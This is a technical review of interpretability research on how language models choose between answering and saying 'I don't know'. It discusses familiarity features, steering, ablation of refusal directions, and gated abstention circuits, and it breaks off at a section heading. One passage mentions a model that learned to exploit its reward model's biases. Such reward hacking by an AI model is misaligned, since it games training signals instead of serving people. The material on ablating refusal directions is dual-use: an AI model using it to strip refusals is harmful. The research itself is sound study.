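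The "known" feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature was active on the invented *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown feature was active only 53% of the time and the known feature 6%. Some of the song titles may have appeared in earlier text, which could explain some of the songs the unknown feature missed.

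Across ordinary web text, the correlation between a token's probability and a feature's activation was 0.07 for the known feature and zero for the unknown one. This suggests that the features don't simply measure how surprising the tokens are, even though an obscure name is hard to predict from the words before it.

### From the base model to the chat model

Google fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 partly on data that encourages it to decline when it would otherwise make something up. Ferrando and colleagues asked this version 100 questions about unknown names while steering it with the features from the base model. They added the unknown feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, using a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Gemma 2 2B then declined almost all the questions about each of the four kinds of name,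 and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known feature lowered refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features in the same way.

They also removed the unknown feature. For every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the feature's direction *d*:

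*W′ = W − (W dᵀ) d*

After this change, no layer could write along *d*, and refusals fell sharply. Results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known feature did not lower refusals.

Steering can be uneven, as the replies to one question show. When asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, the unsteered model named Berlin. With a steering multiple of 200, it replied that it had no access to such details. With 500, which is inside the range the researchers used for their counts, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, without giving a birthplace or declining to answer.

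The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Certain attention heads in later layers copy attributes of a name, such as "Jamaican" or "reggae" for the song "Boombastic", to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown feature lowered their attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known feature raised it. This suggests that even a base model that never declines to answer can use the signal to limit retrieval for names it has no facts about.

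The autoencoders were trained only on base-model activations, yet their features changed what the chat model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. On this view, which is the weaker version of the component account, pretraining teaches the network to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names because the distinction helps it predict text. Fine-tuning then strengthens the path from this signal to refusal, as in the toy model where post-training raised one neuron's weight.

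The experiment does not show that fine-tuning created this connection between the signal and refusal. Testing that would require applying the same push to the base model. If the base model also began to decline to answer, the connection would predate fine-tuning. The transfer is also not very surprising, because a chat model starts from the base model's weights and probably keeps most of its directions.

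Two other papers make the inference more plausible. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions that change how readily a model makes up facts about unknown entities. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, describes a training method that builds the benefit of this kind of steering into the weights, so no intervention is needed while the model runs. Training can therefore make such a connection, but this does not show that ordinary post-training makes it in the same way.

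*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports contrary evidence from the base model. It reports no default refusal in Gemma, whereas Anthropic's researchers reported a default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study identifies 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing all 106 lowered the model's prediction by only 1.8%, against 7.0% for random features, and the study concludes that name recognition is spread over thousands of features. But each random set contained 535 features, so the 106 shared features had slightly more effect per feature. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a distributed signal.

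### Perfect separation, poor steering

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues tested whether the direction that best separates invented from real names is also the direction that makes a model decline to answer. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier perfectly separated the two sets on questions left out of its training (AUROC 1.000).

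The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction that also separated them perfectly. Itai and colleagues' directions, computed the same way, had steered Qwen3-4B as expected, but steering Gemma with this direction made it refuse less and fabricate more.

The researchers built a second direction from the model's output matrix. Adding a token's row in this matrix to the residual stream raises that token's logit. They averaged the rows for cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This direction separated the names about as well as the first. Steering with it reduced fabrication on invented names from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused none of the 50 real questions. So although the direction built from activations pushed the model towards fabrication, not every direction that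 separates the names does.

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output matrix, using words such as "No" and "cannot". They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction from cautious first words and −0.06 with the one from activations. Its cosine with the direction from cautious first words was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four tuned models they tested, which came from three families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

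This cosine was nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2 2B (0.1197) and the chat version (0.1200), and the researchers conclude that pretraining sets the gap between detecting and declining. But both directions come straight from the output matrix, so the match shows only that tuning barely changed the relevant rows of that matrix. Tuning could still have changed the earlier layers.

Another of their measurements is more informative about tuning. In the base model's last layer, real names lay 23.2 units further along the cautious direction than invented ones. After tuning, invented names lay 49.8 units further along it than real ones. Tuning therefore moved unfamiliar names towards the words that open a refusal, as Ferrando and colleagues' inference predicts, but it could have done so without using an existing signal.

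A low cosine also does not predict whether steering will work. Galeone and colleagues used the model's habit of wrapping JSON (a data format) in code markers as a positive case. One direction from the output matrix detected this habit and, when added, eliminated it, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. Yet a direction built from activations was also almost perpendicular to this output-matrix direction. They accept that the cosine describes a gap but does not predict which behaviours can be steered.

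Llama 3.2 1B is also hard to reconcile with a strict separation between detecting unfamiliarity and declining to answer. Its cosine was 0.20, about as low as Gemma's, but it refused every question about invented names and answered the questions about real ones. Some signal of unfamiliarity must affect its refusals in a way that these directions don't capture.

The perfect AUROC may also overstate how well the model represents the limits of its knowledge, because a name like "Norlandia" looks invented. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, separated the two sets with 83% accuracy. Spelling probably isn't the whole explanation, because one attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. But the classifier was trained on the chat model's activations, so its success doesn't show that the base model had the signal.

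On a harder set of questions, unsteered Gemma declined 40% of those with obviously invented names and 13% of those with plausible invented names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The researchers then steered the model with the cautious-word direction, rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose to 73% and 60% respectively, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. This shows that steering can help, but not that the rotation was responsible, because the researchers did not test the unrotated direction on these questions. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced 18 refusals and the unrotated one 17.

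Single autoencoder features did worse in two tests. Galeone and colleagues found one at layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change refusals. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for Ferrando and colleagues' pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 features at once had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it did not improve the model's judgment. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because a starting accuracy of 8% is oddly low for names the model is supposed to know.

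### Ordinary values and extreme ones

A feature that can be used to steer a model may still play little part in its normal behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether this is true of Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

Che and Li first repeated the steering on 400 new questions about unknown names. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, a large effect but well short of 100%. Some of the shortfall comes from how abstentions were counted. Ferrando and colleagues had searched replies for typical refusal phrases, and that method would have given 92% for the same steered replies. Che and Li used a language model as judge, which agreed well with human annotators and did not count a reply as abstention if it contained a refusal phrase but also gave an answer. They also used the weakest steering in the published range.

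The published steering raises the unknown feature to about 118, far above its ordinary values. On 400 questions about unknown names, the feature's value before the threshold step had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Che and Li therefore set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name and changed nothing else.

| Unknown feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| Set to about 15.5 (high but ordinary) | 38.5% |
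| Set to about 118 (the level steering reaches) | 49.0% |

The 1.5-point rise at the ordinary value has a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may be zero. Even the extreme value added only 12 points. The published steering, which also edits every token after the name, added 46, so much of its effect depends on those later tokens.

The known feature failed a similar test. Gemma answers more questions correctly when they use a thing's common name (the game *Battlefield Play4Free*) than when they use a rare one (BFP4F). Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt, at one layer and one token, recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known feature's value recovered none, so the information was present at that layer and token but not in this feature.

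Che and Li included a positive control to check that their test could detect an effect. They fitted a direction for refusing on instruction and set it to the average value it takes when the model refuses. Refusals rose by 29 points, so edits within the ordinary range can change behaviour.

### Installing, removing and rescuing

The best evidence in Che and Li's study comes from swapping values between matched questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question, to see whether the model starts to abstain. Removal copies the other way. With *Y(c, z)* for the rate of abstention on question *c* when the feature has value *z*, and with 0 for known names and 1 for unknown ones,

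*installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]*

*removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]*

Installation and removal are each scored as a share of the natural difference in abstentions between questions about known and unknown names. Across 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 45 questions about known names and 86 about unknown names, a difference of 41. Suppose installing a signal raises the 45 to 56, and removing it lowers the 86 to 61. The installation score is then 11/41, or 0.27, and the removal score is 25/41, or 0.61.

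Those results are for a broader direction that Che and Li built from the difference between average activations for known and unknown names. They tested it because a single autoencoder feature might be a poor match for what the model represents. They also ran a rescue test on some signals. They edited an earlier layer to lower abstention, restored the signal later on, and measured how much of the lost abstention came back.

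| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the method finds strong evidence that a tiny model uses certain features to choose between "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence. The evidence for the two published features for names falls far short of that.

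The broader directions give opposite results in the two models, and a variant of the toy model shows how this can happen. The logit of "I don't know" again starts at −1, and the best surname has a logit of 5. Suppose two signals are active on unfamiliar names and each adds 8 to the "I don't know" logit, bringing it to 15. Removing one signal leaves the logit at 7, so the model still abstains. Installing one for a familiar name also gives 7, so the model abstains on that name. A redundant signal therefore scores high on installation and low on removal, like the one in Llama.

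Now suppose each signal adds only 4. Both together give 7, and the model abstains. Removing one leaves 3, which is too little for the model to abstain, and installing one for a familiar name also gives 3. When abstaining requires both signals, each one scores high on removal and low on installation, as in Gemma. Che and Li mention backup mechanisms as a possible reason for Llama's low removal score but did not test for them.

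### Replies open to the first view

These results do not refute Ferrando and colleagues' inference, because Che and Li removed each signal at only one token in one layer, and other tokens and layers could have made up for the loss. In Che and Li's own control, setting the direction for refusing on instruction to its ordinary non-refusing value at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues had removed the "unknown" feature everywhere, and refusals fell sharply.

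Removing the direction gives better evidence than steering that the model uses it, but the control with random features covered only steering. Deleting a direction from every matrix also deletes anything else the model writes along it, at every token of every prompt, so some of the fall in refusals may be unrelated to unfamiliar names.

The small estimates for the two features are also uncertain. With 148 pairs, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34 for installing the unknown feature and from 0 to 0.39 for removing the known feature. Each feature might account for none of the difference or about a third of it, but the data rule out either one accounting for most of it at the token and layer tested.

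A defender of the first view could also rely on broader directions instead of single features. In Llama, setting one direction at one token to a value it normally takes raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown names. This is hard to explain unless some later part of the network responds to the direction at normal levels. But Che and Li fitted this direction in a tuned model, so it may not have existed before post-training.

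The choice of layer may explain Galeone and colleagues' result. They specify steering mostly in the last six of Gemma's 26 layers, whereas Itai and colleagues' directions worked mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The feature that had no effect was at layer 22, after the two attention heads, in layers 18 and 20, that Ferrando and colleagues singled out as retrieving facts. Steering that late may come after the computation it is supposed to change.

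### Reading, steering and use

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different properties of the signal. A signal is readable if an observer can use it to predict whether a name is familiar. It can steer the model if changing it changes whether the model abstains. The model uses the signal if the signal's ordinary values are part of the reason the model abstains.

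A neuron can respond strongly to unfamiliar names without having any weight on "I don't know", and vice versa. For example, three neurons in the toy model all have an activation of 0 for familiar names. For unfamiliar names, neuron A has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 on "I don't know", so it adds 8 to the logit. Neuron B also has an activation of 4, but its weight is 0, so it adds nothing. Neuron C has a weight of 2 but an activation of only 0.1, so it adds 0.2. The logit for an unfamiliar name is −1 + 8 + 0 + 0.2 = 7.2, which is higher than the surname's logit of 5, so the model abstains.

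A classifier could use any of the three to separate familiar from unfamiliar names perfectly. Steering with B has no effect. Pushing C to 5, fifty times its ordinary level, gives a familiar name a logit of −1 + 10 = 9, and the model abstains when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Yet removing C lowers the logit for an unfamiliar name only from 7.2 to 7.0, and the model still abstains. Removing A lowers it to −0.8, and the model guesses. Only A has much effect on the model's normal behavior, but a researcher who relied on classifiers and strong steering could have picked C.

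The evidence from base models mostly shows that they contain information about what they know. Kadavath and colleagues found such information before any post-training, although it transferred unevenly between tasks. Ferrando and colleagues also found it, but they tested only names. The evidence that steering this signal changes a model's behavior, or that the model uses the signal itself, comes from tuned models with at most 27 billion parameters. That evidence is much stronger for some broad directions than for any single feature.

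Researchers could test whether post-training connected an existing signal to abstention by fitting a direction in the base model and setting it to its ordinary values in both the base and tuned models. If the tuned model then abstained but the base model kept guessing, even when given a few worked examples of abstention, the signal would have come from pretraining and the connection from post-training. If the base model also abstained, much of the connection would have existed before post-training.

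## Is there a circuit that decides between answering and abstaining?

Researchers have found parts of language models that affect whether a model answers or abstains, but they have not shown that these parts are dedicated to that choice or that they came from post-training. Anthropic's researchers describe a "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and that familiar names switch off. A later study of ten open models attributes the choice to about 5% of their components, but removing and amplifying those components did not separate them cleanly into some that produce answers and others that produce abstentions.

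### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computes its replies. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the output of the model's MLP sublayers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, these replace the neurons that do the computing, so the researchers can calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others. They draw these effects as an attribution graph, remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

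One example uses Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Haiku. Without the chat format, Haiku completed the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the probability of an apology. The researchers chose that label because the features are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to answer. These features receive direct input from features that are active on chat-format prompts in general, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen this tendency. The unfamiliar-name features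 seem to be on by default too, because a general feature for first names helps to activate them.

When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. So even an ordinary-looking name can lead to an abstention if it fails to activate the features for known names. These features resemble those that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models.

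The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activations. Activating the "known answer" features made Haiku name a sport for Batkin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also made the model say, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified", but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline that question. Most of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

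*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports similar control in an open model, Gemma 4 12B, where steering along a familiarity direction could make the model refuse every question about well-known names or none about unknown ones.

### A familiar name without the fact

This kind of default can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. When asked the same about Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

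For Batson, the "known answer" features were inactive, and activating them made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of these features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly raised the activity of the "can't answer" features until the model declined to answer.

Even a weak sense that a name is familiar can be enough to make the model answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat format gives the "can't answer" features an activation of 8, familiar names subtract from it, and the model abstains if more than 5 remains. Jordan's name subtracts 8, so the model answers. Batson's subtracts nothing, so the model abstains. Karpathy's subtracts 4, which leaves 4, so the model answers even though it has no paper to name.

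In this example, whether the model abstains depends on how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer. Lindsey's team similarly say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess based on who the question is about.

### Fine-tuning and the limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say fine-tuning taught the model not to make things up when it replies as an assistant. The direct connection from chat-format features to "can't answer" features fits this view. They found a similar connection in a model that had learned to exploit biases in its reward model. Features for those biases were active in every chat, and they think fine-tuning most likely created this connection too.

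However, they did not trace the circuit in Haiku's base model. The pickleball reply and the apology both came from the tuned model, and only the pickleball reply was generated without the chat format. The comparison therefore shows that the tuned model's caution depends on the format, but not how the model behaved before tuning. The small study of Gemma 2 2B's base model found no default refusal, which is consistent with fine-tuning having created the default, but this result may not apply to Haiku, which is a different model.

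The evidence also comes from a few selected prompts. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the researchers describe their published cases as successes. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why an attention head copies information from one token rather than another. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which is a problem when the explanation depends on a feature that another has switched off. The researchers found this suppression by comparing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin.

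Even a complete graph of this kind would not settle whether dedicated components produce abstention. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can represent computation done by many neurons in several layers, so a small group of "can't answer" features could correspond to a computation spread over much of the network.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the network's own components, in ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets: questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. None of these datasets focuses on obscure names, so the study covers different causes of abstention from the Anthropic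 examples.

They measure the choice just before the model writes its first token. The margin is

*Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)*

where *z_abstain* is the highest logit among 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". *z_answer* is the highest logit among all other tokens in the vocabulary. If the best answering token has a logit of 14 and "I" has 15, the margin is −1 and the model will probably abstain.

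The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Still, the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen's team focus on these errors, but the models also favoured abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. A generally weak abstention signal can't explain both kinds of error.

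The margin is easy to divide among components because each attention head and MLP sublayer adds its own vector to the residual stream. With *c_k* for the vector from component *k*, and *u_answer* and *u_abstain* for the two tokens' rows in the output matrix,

*v_k(x) = (u_answer − u_abstain) · c_k(x)*

*Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)*

where *κ* collects the few terms that don't come from a head or an MLP sublayer. A positive *v_k* favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The calculation keeps the final rescaling step fixed and counts only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

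In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels the question unanswerable, but the model replied that they could. The margin was +7.94 in favour of answering, and a single MLP sublayer contributed +8.27. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33, slightly in favour of abstaining.

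### Finding the components by gating

A component can make a large contribution without mattering to the decision, since it might favour answering equally on every question. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method developed for attention heads in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). The method multiplies each component's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Training adjusts only the gates, not the model's weights.

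For equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the training loss is

*L = −½ (Δ̄_answerable − Δ̄_unanswerable) − λ Σ g_k*

where *Δ̄* is the average margin, and the gate for component *k* is *G_k = σ(g_k)*. The first term rewards gates that move the two kinds of question apart. In the first phase, *λ* is 0, so only this term counts. Two further runs then start from the resulting gates. A positive *λ* puts pressure on every gate to open, and a negative *λ* puts pressure on every gate to close. A component matters if its gate resists the pressure.

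A component is "commitment-promoting", or an answering component, if its gate stays open under pressure to close. It is "abstention-promoting", or an abstaining component, if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Components whose gates follow the pressure are excluded. A component had to receive the same label in at least eight of ten runs with different random starting values.

A toy network with five components shows what these labels mean. The numbers are invented averages of each component's contribution to the margin, and *κ* is 0.

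| Component | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | +5 | +3 | +2 | Answering |
| Missing-fact head | 0 | −7 | +7 | Answering |
| Caution head | −2 | −1 | −1 | Abstaining |
| Topic head | +1 | +2 | −1 | Abstaining |
| Grammar MLP | +2 | +2 | 0 | Neither |
| **Margin** | **+6** | **−1** | **+7** | |

This network answers the answerable questions and abstains on the others. Closing the missing-fact head would narrow the gap between the two margins from 7 to 0, so its gate stays open. Closing the caution head would widen the gap to 8, so its gate stays closed. Closing the grammar MLP would not change the gap, and whether its gate opens or closes depends on the pressure applied.

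The labels are misleading. The method calls the missing-fact head an answering component, although it contributes only to abstention and only when the model should abstain. It calls the topic head an abstaining component, although that head always favours answering. Nguyen and colleagues give an example like the topic head in their appendix and explain that the label depends on which kind of question gets the larger contribution, not on the contribution's sign. The same rule explains the missing-fact head's label. Nam and colleagues call the two groups "facilitating" and "interfering", which is more accurate because the first group helps the model separate the two kinds of question and the second hinders it.

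### Ten tuned models

The method found such components in all ten models. Their share of all heads and MLP sublayers ranged from 2.0% (Gemma 3 12B) to 11.8% (Gemma 3 4B), with a median of 5.2%. On average, a quarter of them were MLP sublayers.

Answering components tended to come earlier in the network than abstaining ones. In the first 60% of the layers, they outnumbered abstaining components in every model, and Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B had no abstaining components there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average abstaining component came four or five layers after the average answering one, but in Gemma 3 4B the gap was less than one layer.

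The margin followed a similar course. Nguyen's team added up the contributions layer by layer and found that the total favoured answering through the first 80% of the network, even on questions where the model correctly abstained. On those questions, the total then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late. The team concludes that these models first build up a commitment to answer and then often fail to correct it.

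This can be compatible with the Anthropic account, in which declining is the default and familiarity overrides it, although the two look like opposites. The running total measures only direct effects on the logits, and the decision to abstain may come earlier than those effects, as it may in Ling and colleagues' experiment, where "Unknown" rises late.

The study can't show that tuning created these components, because all ten models had already been through post-training and a base model might have the same ones. Nam and colleagues applied their method to Llama models with and without instruction tuning, using tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. The proportions of facilitating, interfering and irrelevant heads were almost the same across the models. This shows that tuning need not change the overall mix of roles much, though individual heads may have changed roles and none of the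 tasks tested abstention.

### Removing and amplifying the components

If the components had the separate roles their labels describe, removing the answering components would make a model abstain more, and removing the abstaining components would make it answer more. The table shows the percentage of 1,500 test questions on which removing components changed whether the model answered or abstained.

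| Model | Answering components removed: abstain → answer | Answering components removed: answer → abstain | Abstaining components removed: abstain → answer | Abstaining components removed: answer → abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 45.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.7 | 0.1 | 52.9 | 2.3 |
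| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 | 8.6 |
| Ministral 3B | 52.7 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 17.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| Phi-4 mini | 44.9 | 0.1 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
| Phi-4 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| **Mean** | **31.7** | **3.4** | **17.1** | **7.8** |

Removing the answering components made nine of the ten models answer more. Removing the abstaining components also made models answer more on average, but that increase came from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, at 9.2% and 9.5%.

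Nguyen and colleagues explain the first result by saying that the answering components maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, against about 0.07 for random sets of the same size, while removing the abstaining components lowered it by only 0.03. Similarly, when the toy network loses its early MLP and missing-fact head, its margins become +1 on answerable questions and +3 on unanswerable ones, so it answers both, with a larger margin where it should abstain. A similar reversal occurred in Qwen 3.5 4B, whose AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40, below chance.

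But the toy network can't explain the effect of amplifying the same components. Doubling the early MLP and the missing-fact head would lower its margin on unanswerable questions from −1 to −5, so it would abstain more firmly. In the real models, amplifying the answering components up to threefold cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised false answers from 29.6% to 41.8%.

The conflict is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on about 62% of the test questions. Removing the answering components turned nearly all of those abstentions into answers, but amplifying the same components tenfold also eliminated nearly all its false abstentions. If the components simply added to a total that determined whether the model answered, removing and amplifying them would have opposite effects. Much of the effect must therefore come from changes in later layers or from general disruption of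 the network.

A disrupted model could easily appear to be answering in this study, because any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer. If removing a third of a model's MLP sublayers made it start its reply with a comma, the margin would be scored as a decision to answer. The 97.6% agreement with full replies was measured on undamaged models, so it doesn't address this problem.

As expected, amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% and raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The sum of the two error rates barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.2%, so the model became more cautious but no better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. Amplifying the answering components also left the sum almost unchanged.

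Amplifying the answering components by factors of 100 and 1,000 almost eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components by the same factors did not eliminate false answers. In eight of the ten models, the rate of false answers returned to within about two points of where it had started. Nguyen's team conclude that the abstaining components supply a correction too weak to guarantee abstention on its own.

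Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning relies on the rescaling step between layers, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If one component's output is multiplied by 1,000, rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing, and the later layers receive little besides that component's direction. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a test of the component's own effect. But the later layers have also lost nearly all the information about the question. If their output is close to arbitrary, it will rarely begin with one of the 17 abstention tokens, and the model will appear to answer. Amplifying random components by the same factors would help distinguish the two explanations.

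### Does 5% of the components count as dedicated?

The share looks small partly because the researchers count components rather than parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit has 34 of 1,056 components, or 3.2%. But it includes 11 of the model's 32 MLP sublayers, each with about 176 million weights, so it contains roughly a quarter of the model's 8 billion parameters. A set that large could include nearly any computation, and the gating doesn't show which of its neurons matter.

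Nguyen's team also searched only a shortlist of components, gating the 72 to 87 in each model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. This capped the size of the circuit but probably did not shrink it much. When they quadrupled the shortlist in three of the models, the circuits gained at most three components.

A more serious problem is that components can matter for abstention because they matter for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP sublayers for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. With one circuit-finding method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily because they contained mostly the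 same MLP sublayers. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons common to a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

A dedicated abstention circuit should pass the same test. Removing it should change abstention but leave addition mostly intact, and removing the addition circuit should leave abstention mostly intact. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared their circuit with the same number of random components. Li and Subramani also matched their random sets by component type. Type matters here because a random set of 34 components from outside the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B would contain, on average, fewer than one MLP sublayer, while the circuit contains 11. Unless the random sets had similar numbers of MLP sublayers, removing them would do less damage than removing the circuit, even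 if the circuit wasn't specific to abstention.

Information about answerability seems to be concentrated in the selected components. Nguyen's team trained a small classifier on their contributions, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.4% for a classifier trained on the same number of random components. It also reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. But the components were selected because they differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. An existing method that reads the model's full hidden states reached 79.2%, so the circuit is a convenient place to read this information but not the only one.

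Other sets of components might work as well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In models from three families, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer, which is when abstention matters most, and less common when it is confident. The stability of Nguyen's circuits across runs shows only that the same procedure keeps finding the same set.

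The circuit doesn't always determine the outcome either. The sum of its contributions had the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of test questions, and most of the mismatches occurred when the decision was close. In one exception, Ministral 3B was given a passage about an election after which many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures had not returned to parliament, and was asked whose key figures had returned. It replied that Labour's had not, which corrects the false premise but counts as an answer because of its first word. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which favours abstaining, but the full margin was +1.37, so the rest of the network had contributed about +6.6.

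## Do "I don't know" and safety refusal share a mechanism?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it say "I don't know" more often. If safety refusal and abstention depend on the same parts of the network, strengthening those parts for refusal would also increase abstention. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this more plausible by showing that safety refusal depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations.

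Later studies find that saying "I don't know" and refusing unsafe requests overlap inside tuned models, but they disagree about how much. In one set of experiments, safety training also made models abstain more often on harmless factual questions. A shared mechanism is only one possible explanation, and some of the results are evidence against it.

### Directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

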